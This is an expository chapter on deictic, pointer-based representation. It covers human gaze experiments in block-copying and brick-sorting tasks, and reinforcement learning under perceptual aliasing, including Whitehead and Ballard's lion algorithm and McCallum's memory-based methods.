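A hand-built circuit doesn't show that a program could learn the same skills, because the designer has already decided which marker should move and when. Sonja's circuit has 138 units that propose actions and marker movements, and Chapman wrote the rules for choosing among them. WOMBAT, his attempt at a program that would learn such skills, failed at a much simpler video game, and a later program that used trial and error couldn't learn the fruitcake task.

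The most serious gap is in vision. Like Blockhead, Sonja got its information about objects from the game's data, not from a camera. Chapman explained that this matters especially for systems with markers, because each visual operation reduces a whole image to a small amount of information, often a single yes or no, so mistakes are likely to be large. If Blockhead had a camera and mistook a shadow on the right of the table for a block, the model marker would jump to the shadow, and Blockhead would try to copy it. Chapman considered it an open question whether such operations could be made to tolerate noise, and wrote that the plausibility of his model of vision depended on the answer.

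## Eye-movement experiments: how people use gaze as a pointer

Unlike Blockhead and Sonja, people have to see the objects they act on. In 1997 Ballard and colleagues argued that human vision relies on a small number of pointers, above all the direction of gaze.

The eyes jump about three times a second. Psychologists call each jump a saccade and each pause between jumps a fixation. Ballard and colleagues claimed that a fixation binds the object a person is looking at to the current step of their task. Someone opening a door, for example, looks at the knob while reaching for it. The hand can then go where the eyes are pointing, and the brain doesn't need to represent the knob's position in the room.

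They placed this binding at a time scale of about a third of a second. Noticing something takes about 50 milliseconds, which is too short to move the body and collect new information. In ten seconds, a person can plan by imagining what would happen. An eye movement takes about 300 milliseconds, so a person can look up what the next step requires just before taking it.

### Gaze and the memory cell

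A program can redirect the-bee-chasing-me from bee A to bee B by changing one memory cell. Ballard and colleagues argued that a brain needs such a shortcut even more than a computer does, because most cells in the cortex have a fixed meaning that can't easily change. The brain could hardly copy one bee's properties over another's, but when the eyes move from one bee to the other, the same cells start responding to the new bee.

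A person using gaze as a pointer still needs some memory of the object. Bee A's record stays at its address until the program moves it, but somebody can move a mug while a person is looking elsewhere, and the person's eyes may then return to a different mug. Van der Stigchel and Hollingworth (2018) argue that after each saccade people use visual memory to confirm that they are looking at the same object and place as before, and to correct their gaze if it landed slightly off.

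A simpler explanation for fixations is that the eye sees fine detail only in the central one or two degrees of its view. Ballard and colleagues accepted this as one reason, but cited a reading experiment by Kowler and Anton as evidence of another. People reading normal text usually fixated each word once. When the letters were reversed, they fixated every letter, although they could have seen the whole word sharply enough with a single fixation.

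Gaze can point to only one thing at a time, and attention can pick out another without an eye movement. Ballard and colleagues proposed that any further pointers are items in working memory, the small store that keeps information available for a few seconds. They also gave a reason for using as few pointers as possible. If a learner has M pointers and V visual or manual routines, and the task takes s steps, the cost of searching for a new solution could grow as

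(MV)ˢ.

With ten routines and seven steps, this comes to 1.28 billion for two pointers and about 21.9 billion for three. Their simulated block-picking learner used two pointers.

### Copying a pattern of coloured blocks

The main evidence comes from a copying task. A computer screen showed a model made of coloured blocks, a supply of loose blocks, and a workspace for the copy. Seven people moved the blocks with a mouse while an eye tracker measured their gaze direction to within about a quarter of a degree. The colours were random, so people had to deal with the blocks individually. The only instruction was to work as quickly as possible.

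*Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (Pelz, 1995) describes a version with real Duplo blocks on a nearly upright board. Each model had eight blocks in four colours, and the supply had twelve blocks. Participants used one hand and wore an eye tracker on a headband, which let them move their heads freely. Magnetic sensors recorded head and thumb movements.

If people had memorized the model two blocks at a time, they would have needed only four looks at it. Instead, they sometimes fixated it as many as 18 times while copying one pattern. Ballard and colleagues sorted the moves by the order in which people looked at the model, picked up a block and put it down:

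| Order of events for one block | Time | What the person had to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Look at model, pick up, look at model, put down | 3.0 s | Nothing from earlier looks |
| Pick up, look at model, put down | 2.5 s | Colour |
| Look at model, pick up, put down | 2.0 s | Position |
| Pick up, put down | 1.5 s | Colour and position |

All seven people used the first order most often, even though it took twice as long as working from memory. They usually worked from memory only for the last block or two. Ballard and colleagues concluded that the first look supplies the block's colour, which the person needs to choose a loose block, and the second supplies its position, which the person needs only when putting the block down.

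The real blocks gave a similar result. Pelz's 14 participants looked at the model 1.51 times per block on average, or about 12 times for a pattern of eight. Only one averaged less than one look per block. They looked more often than memory limits required, because in an earlier test on a screen, people copied patterns of up to four blocks with few errors after the model had disappeared. But in Pelz's experiment the average fell from 2.0 looks for the first block to 1.2 for the last, so participants were learning part of the pattern as they copied it.

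### Costlier looks and simpler patterns

If people look again because remembering takes effort, they should look less often when looking takes more effort. Ballard and colleagues tested this by moving the model and the workspace 70 degrees apart, and the average fell from 1.3 looks per block to 1.0. With real blocks, Pelz found that the average among nine people fell from 1.43 to 1.17 when they had to turn their head and body to see the model, which added about 420 milliseconds to each look. Eight of the nine looked less often.

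The experimenters made all the blocks the same colour to test whether the extra looks were just a way of passing the time, since the eyes are faster than the hand. The hand still had as far to move, but people needed less information from the model. The average fell from 1.3 looks per block to 0.7 according to Ballard and colleagues, and from 1.6 to 1.0 among the four people in Pelz's account. People mostly gave up the look before picking up a block, as expected when any loose block will do.

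Pelz also tried arranging the coloured blocks in a straight line, which made every position after the first obvious. The average fell from 1.43 to 1.21, but people still often looked at the model between picking up a block and putting it down, when they should have had nothing left to find out. An eye tracker records only where people look, so experimenters have to infer what they wanted to know. Pelz thought they might be looking ahead to the next block, or might find the model as convenient a guide as their half-finished copy.

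### Colours that change during a saccade

A more direct way to find out what people remember is to change something and see whether it disturbs them. If the change happens during a saccade, people don't see the flicker that would otherwise reveal it. In an experiment with three people, the computer changed the colour of one uncopied block during about a quarter of the saccades to the model.

Sometimes the changed block was the one the person was about to copy. If the change came before the person had picked up a loose block, the time spent looking at the model rose by only about 50 milliseconds. The person had looked at the model several times by then, but apparently hadn't kept that block's colour in mind. If the person was already holding a block of the old colour, the increase was 129 milliseconds.

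Even then, people usually didn't notice the change. They looked at a neighbouring block in the model that matched the one in their hand, and put their block in the corresponding place. In deictic terms, the-block-I'm-copying now referred to a different block. This did no harm, because the goal was to reproduce the pattern and loose blocks of the same colour were interchangeable. The same switch would have been a serious mistake if they had been carrying a message to one particular person in a crowd.

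In a related experiment, several uncopied blocks changed colour, and people again failed to notice. When the experimenters told them about the changes and asked how many blocks had changed, the most common answer was one, though most often seven had. Ballard and colleagues took this to mean that people can report only what they are keeping in working memory for the current step.

### Following targets without knowing which is which

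The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already proposed that vision uses pointers. His "visual indexes" stay attached to objects regardless of what the objects look like. Ballard and colleagues credited him with the idea but noted that in their theory the task determines where the pointers go, while in his, things in the scene attract them.

Pylyshyn tested his theory by having people track several objects at once. In a typical display, a few of eight or ten identical shapes flash to show that they are the targets, and then all the shapes move around at random. When they stop, the viewer has to pick out the targets. People can usually follow about four or five. Since the shapes look alike, the viewer can't find the targets again by their appearance and has to keep track of them while they move.

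In experiments published in 2004, Pylyshyn tested whether people who can track targets also know which target is which. He gave each target an identity, such as a number or a starting position, and asked for it at the end. People did poorly even on targets they had tracked successfully. They tended to lose the identities when objects came close together, and they mixed up two targets more often than a target and a non-target.

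If targets 1 and 2 pass close to each other and the viewer's pointers switch places, the viewer will still pick out the right set of objects but will swap the numbers of those two. With four targets, only one of the 24 ways to number the right objects is correct.

The difference corresponds to two kinds of robot goal. "Keep the marked boxes away from the door" requires only that the robot know which boxes are marked. "Bring me the box I marked first" also requires it to know which marked box is which, and a tracker that passes a test of the first ability may lack the second. The finding also qualifies Santore and Shapiro's result that people can identify an object they have watched continuously. Their participants followed a single robot, whereas someone who divides attention among several identical objects can lose track of which is which even while watching them all.

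### Objections to the copying experiments

The journal published the article with comments from other researchers and a reply. In one comment, *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?*, Bogacz (1997) asked why people should be slower when they look twice if pointing makes the task simpler. She suggested that they looked often because the task was new and they were checking their work carefully. She also asked for records of how their looking changed with practice.

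Ballard and colleagues replied that looking back is faster than memorizing the whole model first. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people could have saved time by memorizing two or three blocks at a time. Ballard's group also argued that pointers should be most useful in an unfamiliar task, since the brain hasn't yet found a more compact way to store what it needs. On that view, Bogacz's explanation is largely compatible with theirs.

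In another experiment, people repeatedly built the same object from toy bars, screws, wheels and nuts. Between the first and eighth attempts, the number of looks at the model fell by a factor of almost four, but people still looked more than once per part. By the 25th attempt, they could build the object from memory.

In *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world*, Epelboim (1997) objected that the coloured patterns had no meaning or use and gave people no opportunity to learn. She wrote that a three-year-old can put together a simple toy truck without consulting the picture, because the child knows what a truck is. She expected pointing to matter much less in everyday life, where most tasks are familiar or soon become so. The toy-assembly results partly support her, because people eventually stopped needing the model, though this took many more repetitions than one might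 expect for a small toy.

Epelboim had other evidence that looking isn't always a substitute for remembering. In one experiment, she had people tap two, four or six targets on a table in a fixed order, ten times in a row. They became faster and searched less, yet they still looked at every target just before tapping it, even when there were only two. They also couldn't do the task with their eyes closed. Epelboim concluded that they needed to see each target to guide the hand. Ballard and colleagues agreed that eye movements also serve this purpose and said their own task showed it too.

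Two other objections concerned the set-up. Fischer suspected the model might simply be where people's eyes tended to rest. Ballard and colleagues replied that every fixation in the wide layout had seemed purposeful, but conceded that this might not settle the matter. Feldman thought people would memorize more if they had to hold open a door to see the model. In a partial test, the model disappeared whenever people placed blocks in the workspace. People still looked at the model about as often as when it was always visible.

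Wilson asked whether "pointer" means the same thing throughout the theory. Gaze and attention connect a person to something in the world, but it is less clear what an item in working memory points to, except through what the person saw earlier. Ballard and colleagues answered that the brain needs an internal pointer only when the eyes aren't on the object, and suggested that the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, reactivates the brain state from when the eyes were on it.

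That proposal concerns mechanism and is compatible with Wilson's distinction. While a person looks at a mug, light from the mug keeps the connection up to date. Once the person looks away, the internal pointer is accurate only if the mug stays where it was. The same difference applies to a robot's markers for objects inside and outside the camera's view.

### Sorting bricks in virtual reality

Later experiments moved the task into virtual reality, where the computer can change an object while a person is holding it. In a 2003 study by Triesch and others, people moved tall and short bricks onto conveyor belts, and one brick in ten changed height on the way. People rarely noticed the change when height had no role in their instructions, noticed it more often when they had to pick up the tall bricks first, and noticed it most often when height also determined which belt to use.

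*Task Demands Control Acquisition and Storage of Visual Information* (Droll, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2005) extended this to 72 people. Participants wore a headset and felt the bricks through devices attached to the thumb and index finger. Each brick was red or blue, wide or narrow, and tall or short, and had thick or thin stripes. A sign showed which kind of brick to pick up. A second sign showed which kind belonged on which belt, but only after the person had lifted a brick. In fewer than a tenth of the trials, one of the brick's features changed during a saccade while the person was carrying it. The experimenters had told participants that this could happen, and anyone who noticed the change was supposed to drop the brick into a bin.

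People generally missed the changes, and how often they noticed depended on whether the feature mattered for picking up the brick or putting it down. This agrees with Ballard and colleagues. But Droll and colleagues also examined where people looked after reading the second sign. If people avoid using memory, they should have looked back at the brick in their hand to check its colour or height.

When the same feature determined both choices, people's next look went straight to a belt in 80% of cases and back to the brick in 19%. When the second choice depended on a different feature, the figures were 70% and 29%. So people relied more on memory than in the copying task, even for a feature they hadn't yet used. The comparison between the two conditions is imperfect because everyone did the one-feature version first. The eye-movement figures come from the 43 people whose recordings were good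 enough.

Relying on memory can cause errors in this task. Droll and colleagues inferred from how people sorted the changed bricks that people may have missed changes because they never updated the feature they had stored. Someone could pick up a red brick, carry it while it turned blue, and put it on the belt for red bricks. While the person carried the brick, the-brick-I'm-carrying still referred to the right object, but the stored aspect the-brick-I'm-carrying-is-red had become false.

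Other copying experiments suggest that people remember more about where things are than the 1997 article implied. Hayhoe, Karn and colleagues (2001) found that people use precise spatial memory to aim their saccades, and that regularities in the layout affect where they look. They contrasted this with the common view that people keep only a sparse, abstract record of a scene. Luo and Franchak (2022) studied how the effort of moving and the difficulty of memorizing affect the trade-off between looking and remembering. They also list other influences from earlier research, including time limits, the consequences of errors and previous training. How much people look and how much they remember therefore depend on the conditions.

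### From human gaze to robot goals

The human preference for looking again isn't in itself a reason to build robots that do the same. A fixed camera can photograph the whole table at once, and storing the colours and positions of eight blocks takes almost no computer memory. The limit on the number of pointers may also be specific to brains. Bryson and Lowe, in *Cognition without Representational Redescription*, suggested that it comes from the rhythms in which nerve cells fire, only a few of which can run at once without interfering. Ballard and colleagues replied that direct evidence for this mechanism was lacking. If the mechanism does exist, it doesn't limit the number of markers a robot can use.

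Another reason for a robot to look again is that somebody may have moved or changed the object. The experiments suggest when to check. In the copying task, people needed a block's colour before picking one up and its position before putting it down. A designer could use recordings of people doing a task to decide which entities and aspects a robot should register, and when. Agre and Chapman had to work this out for Pengi by studying the game themselves. But the designer should also specify which features to check again, because people in the brick experiments often missed changes in an object they were holding.

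The experiments support using roles to carry out a task, but they don't test roles in the goal itself, so they provide little evidence about how to write the goal. The experimenters gave the goal in advance, and it always concerned kinds of objects, such as a pattern of colours or the tall bricks. No participant had to deliver one particular red block among several.

Gaze may be more directly useful when a robot has to work out what a person is referring to. In the copying task, people's eyes reached the loose blocks and the workspace about a second before their hands did. A robot that could track a person's eyes would have that second to predict which block the person was going to take. In a tutoring experiment by the psychologist Velichkovsky, experts could use their gaze to make spoken instructions to novices less ambiguous, and the fixations they used for this were unusually long, over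 half a second. A robot would have to distinguish these fixations from other looks, because someone who says "put that one on the tray" may be looking at the block, at the tray, or at a model across the table to check what comes next.

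## Learning by trial and error: why different situations look the same

The people in the copying experiments already knew what to look for in the model. A robot that learns only from rewards must learn where to look while it is still learning what to do. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) gave a simulated robot arm a deictic representation and a Q-learning program, and found that the two work badly together. The robot has to attend to the right blocks to learn the task, but it can't know which blocks those are until it has learned the task.

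### Two markers and 20 bits

The robot picks up and puts down coloured blocks. Its action marker determines which block the arm will grasp, or what it will put a block on. Its attention marker only gathers information. Everything the robot senses fits into 20 bits:

- Four bits describe the whole scene: whether it contains anything red, green or blue, and whether the hand is holding something.
- Seven bits describe the thing under the action marker: its colour (two bits), whether it is a block or the table, how many blocks are on top of it (two bits), whether it is directly on the table, and whether it is in the hand.
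- Another seven bits give the same information about the thing under the attention marker.
- Two bits register whether the markers are in line vertically and horizontally.

The robot has 14 commands. Eight are overt actions: grasp the block under the action marker, place the held block there, or move the action marker to something red, something green, something blue, the top of the stack, the bottom of the stack or the table. The other six are perceptual actions, which move the attention marker to the same six targets. Whitehead and Ballard counted moving the action marker as overt because it changes what the arm will do next, even though no block moves.

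None of this requires a name for any block. If the robot sends a marker to something red and there are several red blocks, the marker goes to the first one the visual system finds. If there are none, the marker stays where it is.

Twenty bits have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, however many blocks are on the table. But with such a small description, the robot can register the details of only two blocks at once, so it can't learn a task in which a decision depends on the details of three.

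### One internal state for several situations

Whitehead and Ballard treated the robot's internal state i as a function

i = P(s, c),

where s is the state of the world and c is the configuration of the robot's senses, which here means the objects its markers are on. In one of their examples, both markers are on a blue block in two differently arranged piles, and the 20 bits are the same for both piles. In another, the pile stays the same but the attention marker is on a green block instead of the blue one, and the bits are different. One internal state can therefore stand for many situations, and one situation can produce many internal states. The year before, Whitehead and Ballard (1990), in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*, had named this overlap perceptual aliasing.

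Perceptual aliasing also makes the representation small. A robot that has to pick up a green block gains nothing by distinguishing two piles that differ only in some unrelated stack. But aliasing is a problem when the difference affects what the robot should do. If both markers are on other blocks, the robot's 20 bits may be the same whether the green block is free to grasp or has three blocks on top of it that the robot must clear first.

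Those two situations require different actions. Whitehead and Ballard showed that aliasing can cause trouble even when two situations that look the same require the same action.

### How a good policy undoes itself

Their example is a chain of seven states, s0 to s6, followed by a goal g. In each state the robot can go left or right, and it receives a reward of 5000 when it enters g. The discount factor is 0.8, so a state from which the robot needs d moves to reach the goal has a true value of

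5000 × 0.8^(d − 1).

This gives 2048 for s2, which is five moves away, and 4000 for s5, which is two moves away. The best policy is to go right everywhere. Now suppose the robot can tell all the states apart except s2 and s5, which look the same to it and so share a single internal state.

Whitehead and Ballard plotted the resulting values. A short calculation from their set-up gives exact figures. Suppose that the robot starts each trial at s0 and always goes right, so it passes through s2 and s5 equally often. One-step Q-learning estimates each state's value from the reward on the next move and the estimated value of the state that follows. After the merged state comes s3 half the time and s6 half the time. If m is the merged state's value and V stands for the value of each other state, then

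m = ½ × 0.8 × V(s3) + ½ × 0.8 × V(s6).

V(s6) is 5000, because the next move earns the reward. From s3, the robot goes to s4 and then to the merged state, so V(s4) = 0.8m and V(s3) = 0.64m. Substituting these values gives m = 0.256m + 2000, so m is about 2688. The last column of the table gives the values for a robot that waits until the end of each trial and averages the discounted rewards it actually received.

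| State | True value | One-step learning | Averaging whole trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1311 | 1720 | 1311 |
| s1 | 1638 | 2151 | 1638 |
| s2 (looks like s5) | 2048 | 2688 | 3024 |
| s3 | 2560 | 1720 | 2560 |
| s4 | 3200 | 2151 | 3200 |
| s5 (looks like s2) | 4000 | 2688 | 3024 |
| s6 | 5000 | 5000 | 5000 |

The true values rise all the way to the goal, but the values learned by one-step learning peak at s2 and then fall. Whitehead and Ballard called this peak an "aberrational maximum". At s3, going back to the merged state looks worth 0.8 × 2688, or about 2151, while going on to s4 looks worth only 0.8 × 2151, or about 1720. The robot therefore changes its policy at s3 and turns back. But turning back at s3 always leads to s2, never to s5, so the robot moves away from the goal.

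The new policy doesn't last either. A robot that turns back at s3 moves back and forth between s2 and s3 and rarely reaches s5, so the merged value falls. The robot's estimate for going on from s3 stays near 1720 because it rarely goes on. Once the merged value drops below 2151, going back looks worse than going on, and the robot heads right again. It reaches s5 more often, the merged value climbs, and the cycle repeats.

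The assumption of equal visits affects the numbers but not the direction of the mistake. Because s4 comes just before the merged state, its estimated value settles at 0.8 times the merged value, whatever that is. Once the estimates settle, going back therefore looks 1.25 times as good as going on.

Whitehead and Ballard concluded that the robot would keep switching policies indefinitely. Crook (2006) disagreed in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, reporting that one-step Q-learning can settle on the best policy for this problem under conditions that aren't particularly restrictive, though not necessarily with the right values. The calculation suggests one way this could happen. The robot updates its estimate for turning back at s3 only when it turns back there. If it stops making random moves while that estimate is below 1720, it will keep going right.

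### Waiting for the actual reward

One-step learning goes wrong here because it treats each internal state as a real state of the world. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland et al., 2024) explains that one-step learning therefore computes the values for a different, averaged world. In the averaged chain, a robot that goes right from s4 might end up back at s2, so s4 looks much worse than it is.

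A robot that averages whole trials doesn't make this mistake. It still can't tell s2 from s5, so it gives both the average of their true values, 3024. But its other values are correct, because it estimates the value of turning back at s3 from what happens after it turns back. Reaching the goal that way takes six moves, so turning back is worth 1638, compared with 2560 for going on, and the robot keeps the good policy.

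Many learning programs have a setting, λ, that mixes the two methods. The program learns from one step at a time at λ = 0 and from whole trials at λ = 1. Allen and colleagues proved that the two settings give the same values if the Markov assumption holds for what the robot observes, and that the values almost always differ in a broad class of problems where it doesn't hold. In the chain, the two estimates for the merged state differ by 336. A robot can calculate this difference without knowing what it fails to see, so it can use the difference as a warning that its description of the situation leaves something out.

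Learning from whole trials doesn't fully solve the problem. Crook cites an example by Pendrith and McGarity in which discounting keeps most learning programs from settling on the best policy available without memory. But without the discount, every state in the chain would be worth 5000, and the values would no longer show which way the goal is. In one of Crook's mazes, where moves carried no penalty, two learning programs were tested on whether they found policies that reached the goal from every starting point. They succeeded in at most 3 of 100 runs without discounting, and in nearly every run with a discount factor of 0.9 and suitable settings. Adding a small penalty for each move also makes the values show the way to the goal again.

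More recently, Gözel (2026) confirmed in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* that aliasing can drive a robot away from a good policy it already has. Gözel analyzed a controller that observes one quantity while a hidden one keeps disturbing it. The best policy that used only the current observation incurred a 10.4% higher penalty than an ideal controller with complete information. A standard learning program would settle on a policy with a penalty 35% higher than that of the best policy. When Gözel started the program at the best policy, it moved away in all six runs.

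Raising λ fixed this, and most of the improvement came between 0.98 and 0.99. The right value depends on how long the hidden quantity continues to have an effect. In Gözel's tests with neural networks, supplying the last 32 observations made no clear difference, although tests with an earlier version of the software had shown a benefit. The tests covered only one kind of control problem, so they don't establish how much a robot that handles blocks would benefit from memory.

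### Consistent states

Whitehead and Ballard kept one-step learning and changed which internal states the robot relies on. A robot with a movable marker can represent the same situation with several internal states, some of which may be free of harmful aliasing. Whitehead and Ballard called those states consistent.

The definition starts with a decision, which is an internal state paired with a command. The same decision can correspond to different actions in different states of the world. It is consistent if they all have the same value under the best policy. In symbols, there must be a number k such that

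Q*(s, a) = k

for every world state s and action a that the decision can stand for. An internal state is consistent if it has a consistent decision that amounts to the best action in every world state it can represent.

The merged state in the chain fails this test because going right, though best in both s2 and s5, is worth 2048 in one and 4000 in the other. In the block task, the robot's internal states are consistent if its attention marker is on the green block, because the bits then show how many blocks have to be removed before the arm can grasp it. With the marker on a blue block, the same bits can occur when the green block is at any depth in a stack.

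### The lion algorithm

The program doesn't know in advance which internal states are consistent. Whitehead and Ballard's "lion" algorithm finds out by checking whether the robot's estimates turn out to be too high. Before each overt action, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It looks around by carrying out four perceptual actions. With its starting view, this gives it up to five internal states for the same situation.
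2. It takes the highest value among these views as the value of the present situation. It discounts this value, adds any reward it has just received, and compares the result with the estimate behind its previous overt action. If that estimate was too high, it resets the estimate to zero. Otherwise it raises the estimate part of the way, as in ordinary Q-learning.
3. It chooses its next overt action by comparing every pairing of a view with an overt action. Five different views and eight actions make 40 pairings, and the robot takes the action from the pairing with the highest estimate. One time in ten, it picks an action at random instead.
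4. It finds the view with the highest estimate for the chosen action. That pairing is the "lion", because it takes the lion's share of the credit or blame for the result. The other views' estimates for that action change too, but much more slowly and in proportion to the lion's error.

The robot then acts and starts again. It also learns values for its perceptual actions by ordinary Q-learning. Views with a history of overestimates have low values, so the robot gradually learns to move its attention marker to objects that give it consistent views.

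Suppose the robot in the chain has a second view that distinguishes s2 from s5, and the merged view's estimate for going right is 2688. In s2 the robot relies on this estimate, goes right and arrives at s3. If its estimate for s3 is correct, the move was worth 0.8 × 2560 = 2048, so 2688 was too high and the robot resets it to zero. The next time the robot is in s2, the second view can become the lion, the view it relies on. That view's estimate rises to 2048 and stays there, because the same move from s2 always has the same result. In s5, the second view gives a different internal state, whose estimate rises to 4000.

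A consistent lion is safe from suppression only if the robot also has consistent lions for every situation between the current one and the goal. The robot therefore learns backwards, starting with situations one move from the reward. It also gives up on a trial after a fixed number of overt actions, so it doesn't spend long on problems it isn't ready to learn.

McCallum describes the lion algorithm as avoiding aliased states altogether, which works only if some path to the goal contains no aliased states. In the block task, the robot can often find such a path by moving its attention marker, without changing the sequence of block arrangements.

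Whitehead and Ballard had first tried a milder method from John Grefenstette, which lowers an estimate more when the results vary more. It did poorly in a block-stacking task. They thought one reason was that the robot meets some of the situations behind an internal state more often than others. If it meets s2 a hundred times and s5 once, the results hardly vary, and the merged state looks reliable. The lion algorithm, by contrast, can suppress an estimate after a single result that is lower than expected.

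### Results with a pile of four blocks

In the main test, randomly arranged piles of four blocks arrived on a simulated conveyor belt. Each pile contained exactly one green block, and the robot received a reward of 5000 for picking it up. After 30 overt actions without success, the robot moved on to the next pile. A run consisted of 1000 piles, and Whitehead and Ballard averaged the results of 200 runs.

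At first the robot failed on nearly every pile. By the end of a run it needed just under 12 overt actions on average, about 125% of the optimal number. It learned the easiest piles first:

| Blocks on top of the green one | Trials before the robot began to improve |
|---|---|
| None | It improved immediately |
| One | 10–20 |
| Two | 50–60 |
| Three | 70–80 |

The robot eventually learned to solve all but the hardest piles reliably. It failed on about 10% of the hardest ones, which had three blocks on top of the green block, partly because of the time limit. Judging from the list of commands, removing a block takes five overt actions: move the action marker to the green block, move it to the top of the stack, grasp, move the marker to the table, and place. Marking and grasping the green block takes another two, so the hardest piles need 17 actions, leaving 13 of the allowed 30 for mistakes.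 Whitehead and Ballard noted that with a limit of about 40 actions, the robot almost always solved even these piles.

A tenth of the robot's overt actions were random, so it could hardly have matched the optimum. Its chance of taking 17 actions without a random choice was only about one in six. Some of its perceptual actions were also random, and four looks weren't always enough to find a consistent view.

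The estimates remained less reliable than the robot's behaviour. After 1000 trials, the lion's estimate was still too high about 5% of the time when the green block was free, and about 45% of the time when it had three blocks on top. If the robot resets a correct estimate for a situation near the goal, its estimates for earlier situations look too high, and it resets those too. It may then get stuck in a loop until it gives up or happens on a situation it can handle.

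Whitehead and Ballard also tested the robot with up to 20 extra blocks in the pile. The robot took slightly longer and succeeded slightly less often, especially on the hardest piles. It still had only 20 bits and 14 commands, so this is good evidence that a deictic description can keep learning manageable as the number of objects grows.

The published graphs are weaker evidence for the lion algorithm itself, because they compare the robot only with optimal and random behaviour, not with ordinary Q-learning using the same two markers. They also include no robot with a name for each block, so they can't show whether names would have made the task harder. Finney and colleagues later tested this directly. In Crook's experiments, simpler learning programs that could choose where to look found workable policies more reliably than the lion algorithm did.

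### Roles in the description, a kind in the goal

As in Finney and colleagues' experiment, the goal was kind-based (any green block would do), and only the robot's description of the situation was deictic. The simulation controlled when the robot received the reward, so the robot never had to interpret the goal. Each pile in the main test also had only one green block, so the robot had only one block it could pick up to meet the goal.

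An identity-based goal would have been much harder for this robot. Suppose two identical green blocks stand uncovered on the table and the robot is rewarded only for picking up BLOCK-43. The robot's 20 bits don't show which of the two blocks is under the action marker. After a few successes, its estimate for grasping a green block rises towards 5000. Then it picks up the other block and gets nothing, so the lion algorithm resets the estimate to zero. Moving the attention marker doesn't help, because all the bits that describe one green block can also describe the other.

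### Where the algorithm fails

The lion algorithm requires that the same action always have the same result. If a stack tips over once by chance, the robot resets a good estimate to zero, and the further resets that follow can destroy a working policy. Whitehead and Ballard suggested tolerating small overestimates, or lowering an estimate to 95% of the disappointing result instead of to zero, but they hadn't tested either idea. Crook points out that sensor noise causes similar trouble. These are serious restrictions for a physical robot, because its gripper sometimes slips and its camera sometimes misreads a colour.

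The robot also has no memory of its earlier observations. In Whitehead and Ballard's example, a bus driver who hears the bell has to remember it until the next stop, because looking around at the stop won't show that somebody rang.

Another condition is that every situation must have at least one consistent view. The fruitcake task doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that can see only four blocks at once can never confirm that all nine letters are in place. Chapman's hand-built program had solved the task with a few markers, so Whitehead and Ballard accepted that adding more wasn't a satisfactory answer.

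An internal state is consistent only if the situations it represents have equal values, not just the same best action. "If there is a block on top of the one I want, remove the top block" is a good rule for a stack of any height, and a robot needs only one bit to follow it. But a tall stack is further from the goal than a short one, so this bit gives an inconsistent internal state, which the lion algorithm suppresses. The robot has to know the stack's height instead, and its two bits can distinguish only four heights. The lion algorithm thus rules out the kind of repetition that kept Chapman's program small.

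Crook also criticizes the algorithm for separating looking from acting. Moving can reveal something that was out of sight, and shifting one's gaze can affect other people by showing them what one is about to do. A robot that must always look around before acting also wastes time when it already knows what to do.

The robot also has to choose between its views, although combining them might work better. According to Crook, Ming Tan designed a program in the early 1990s that builds a description from several tests of the scene and adds another test when two different situations get the same description. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) takes a related approach to camera images, using a program that starts with few visual features and selects more to remove the aliasing. Both methods can make the description longer, which loses some of the compactness of having only two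 markers.

### Training the eye and the hand together

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train physical robots to look around. *Eye, Robot* (2025) describes a robot arm with a mechanical eyeball, built at the University of California, Berkeley. The hand learns by imitating demonstrations, while the eye learns by reinforcement and receives a reward when the hand correctly predicts the demonstrated action from what the eye is looking at. In one task, the robot looks for a towel, grasps it, then shifts its gaze to the bucket where the towel belongs. The demonstrations reduce the difficulty that Whitehead and Ballard started from by showing what the hand should do while the eye is still learning where to look.

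Another solution is to let the robot see more during training than it will see later. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* describes a method that uses extra sensors during training to estimate values more accurately. Gözel's analysis supports this approach, because the bias disappeared when the part of the program that estimates values had access to the full state. In the chain, an extra sensor that distinguished s2 from s5 would let the robot learn their true values of 2048 and 4000. The values of s3 and s4 would then be correct too, and the robot would learn to keep going right. After training, it would no longer need the sensor, because going right is the best move in both of the states that look alike.

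## Comparing role-based and name-based learners, with and without memory

A robot without an extra sensor can sometimes tell look-alike situations apart by remembering what it has just done. Suppose a simulated robot has to pick up a green block and is looking at a red one. If the red block is on top of the green one, the robot should remove it; otherwise, it should leave the red block alone and look for the green one. The robot sees the same thing in both cases, but if it remembers that it just looked up from a green block, it can tell that the red block is in the way.

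McCallum (1995) used this kind of short-term memory in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*. McCallum's method splits aliased states instead of avoiding them as the lion algorithm does. According to Finney and colleagues, the method needed only one marker for Whitehead and Ballard's block task. However, a teacher chose some of the robot's actions during training.

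### Deciding what to remember

The simplest memory is a window that holds the last few observations. *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* points out that most tasks require different amounts of memory at different steps, so a fixed window is often too long or too short. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the window's length. With 2,500 possible observations, a window of three has 2,500³, or about 15.6 billion, possible sequences.

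McCallum's alternative, introduced in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993), was to remember something only if it helps to predict reward. His later program U-Tree, described in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996), applies the same test to past events and to individual features of what the robot sees now. U-Tree records every action, observation and reward, and grows a tree that sorts these records into groups. Each group at the end of a branch is one internal state with its own Q-values.

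At first all the records are in one group. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It tries out a distinction, such as whether the robot was looking at something green one step ago, and sorts a group's records accordingly.
2. It estimates the discounted reward that followed each record.
3. It compares the rewards in the new subgroups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For two sets of numbers, this test uses D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|, where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the fractions of each set that are no greater than x.
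4. If D is too large to be a matter of chance, the program makes the distinction permanent, and the subgroups become separate internal states.

In the block example, picking up the red block brings the reward closer in one subgroup and wastes time in the other, so the program keeps the distinction. If it makes no difference whether the robot saw a blue block three steps ago, the program doesn't store that fact. The test uses many results at once, so a single unlucky result has little effect, whereas the lion algorithm can discard a good estimate after one unlucky result.

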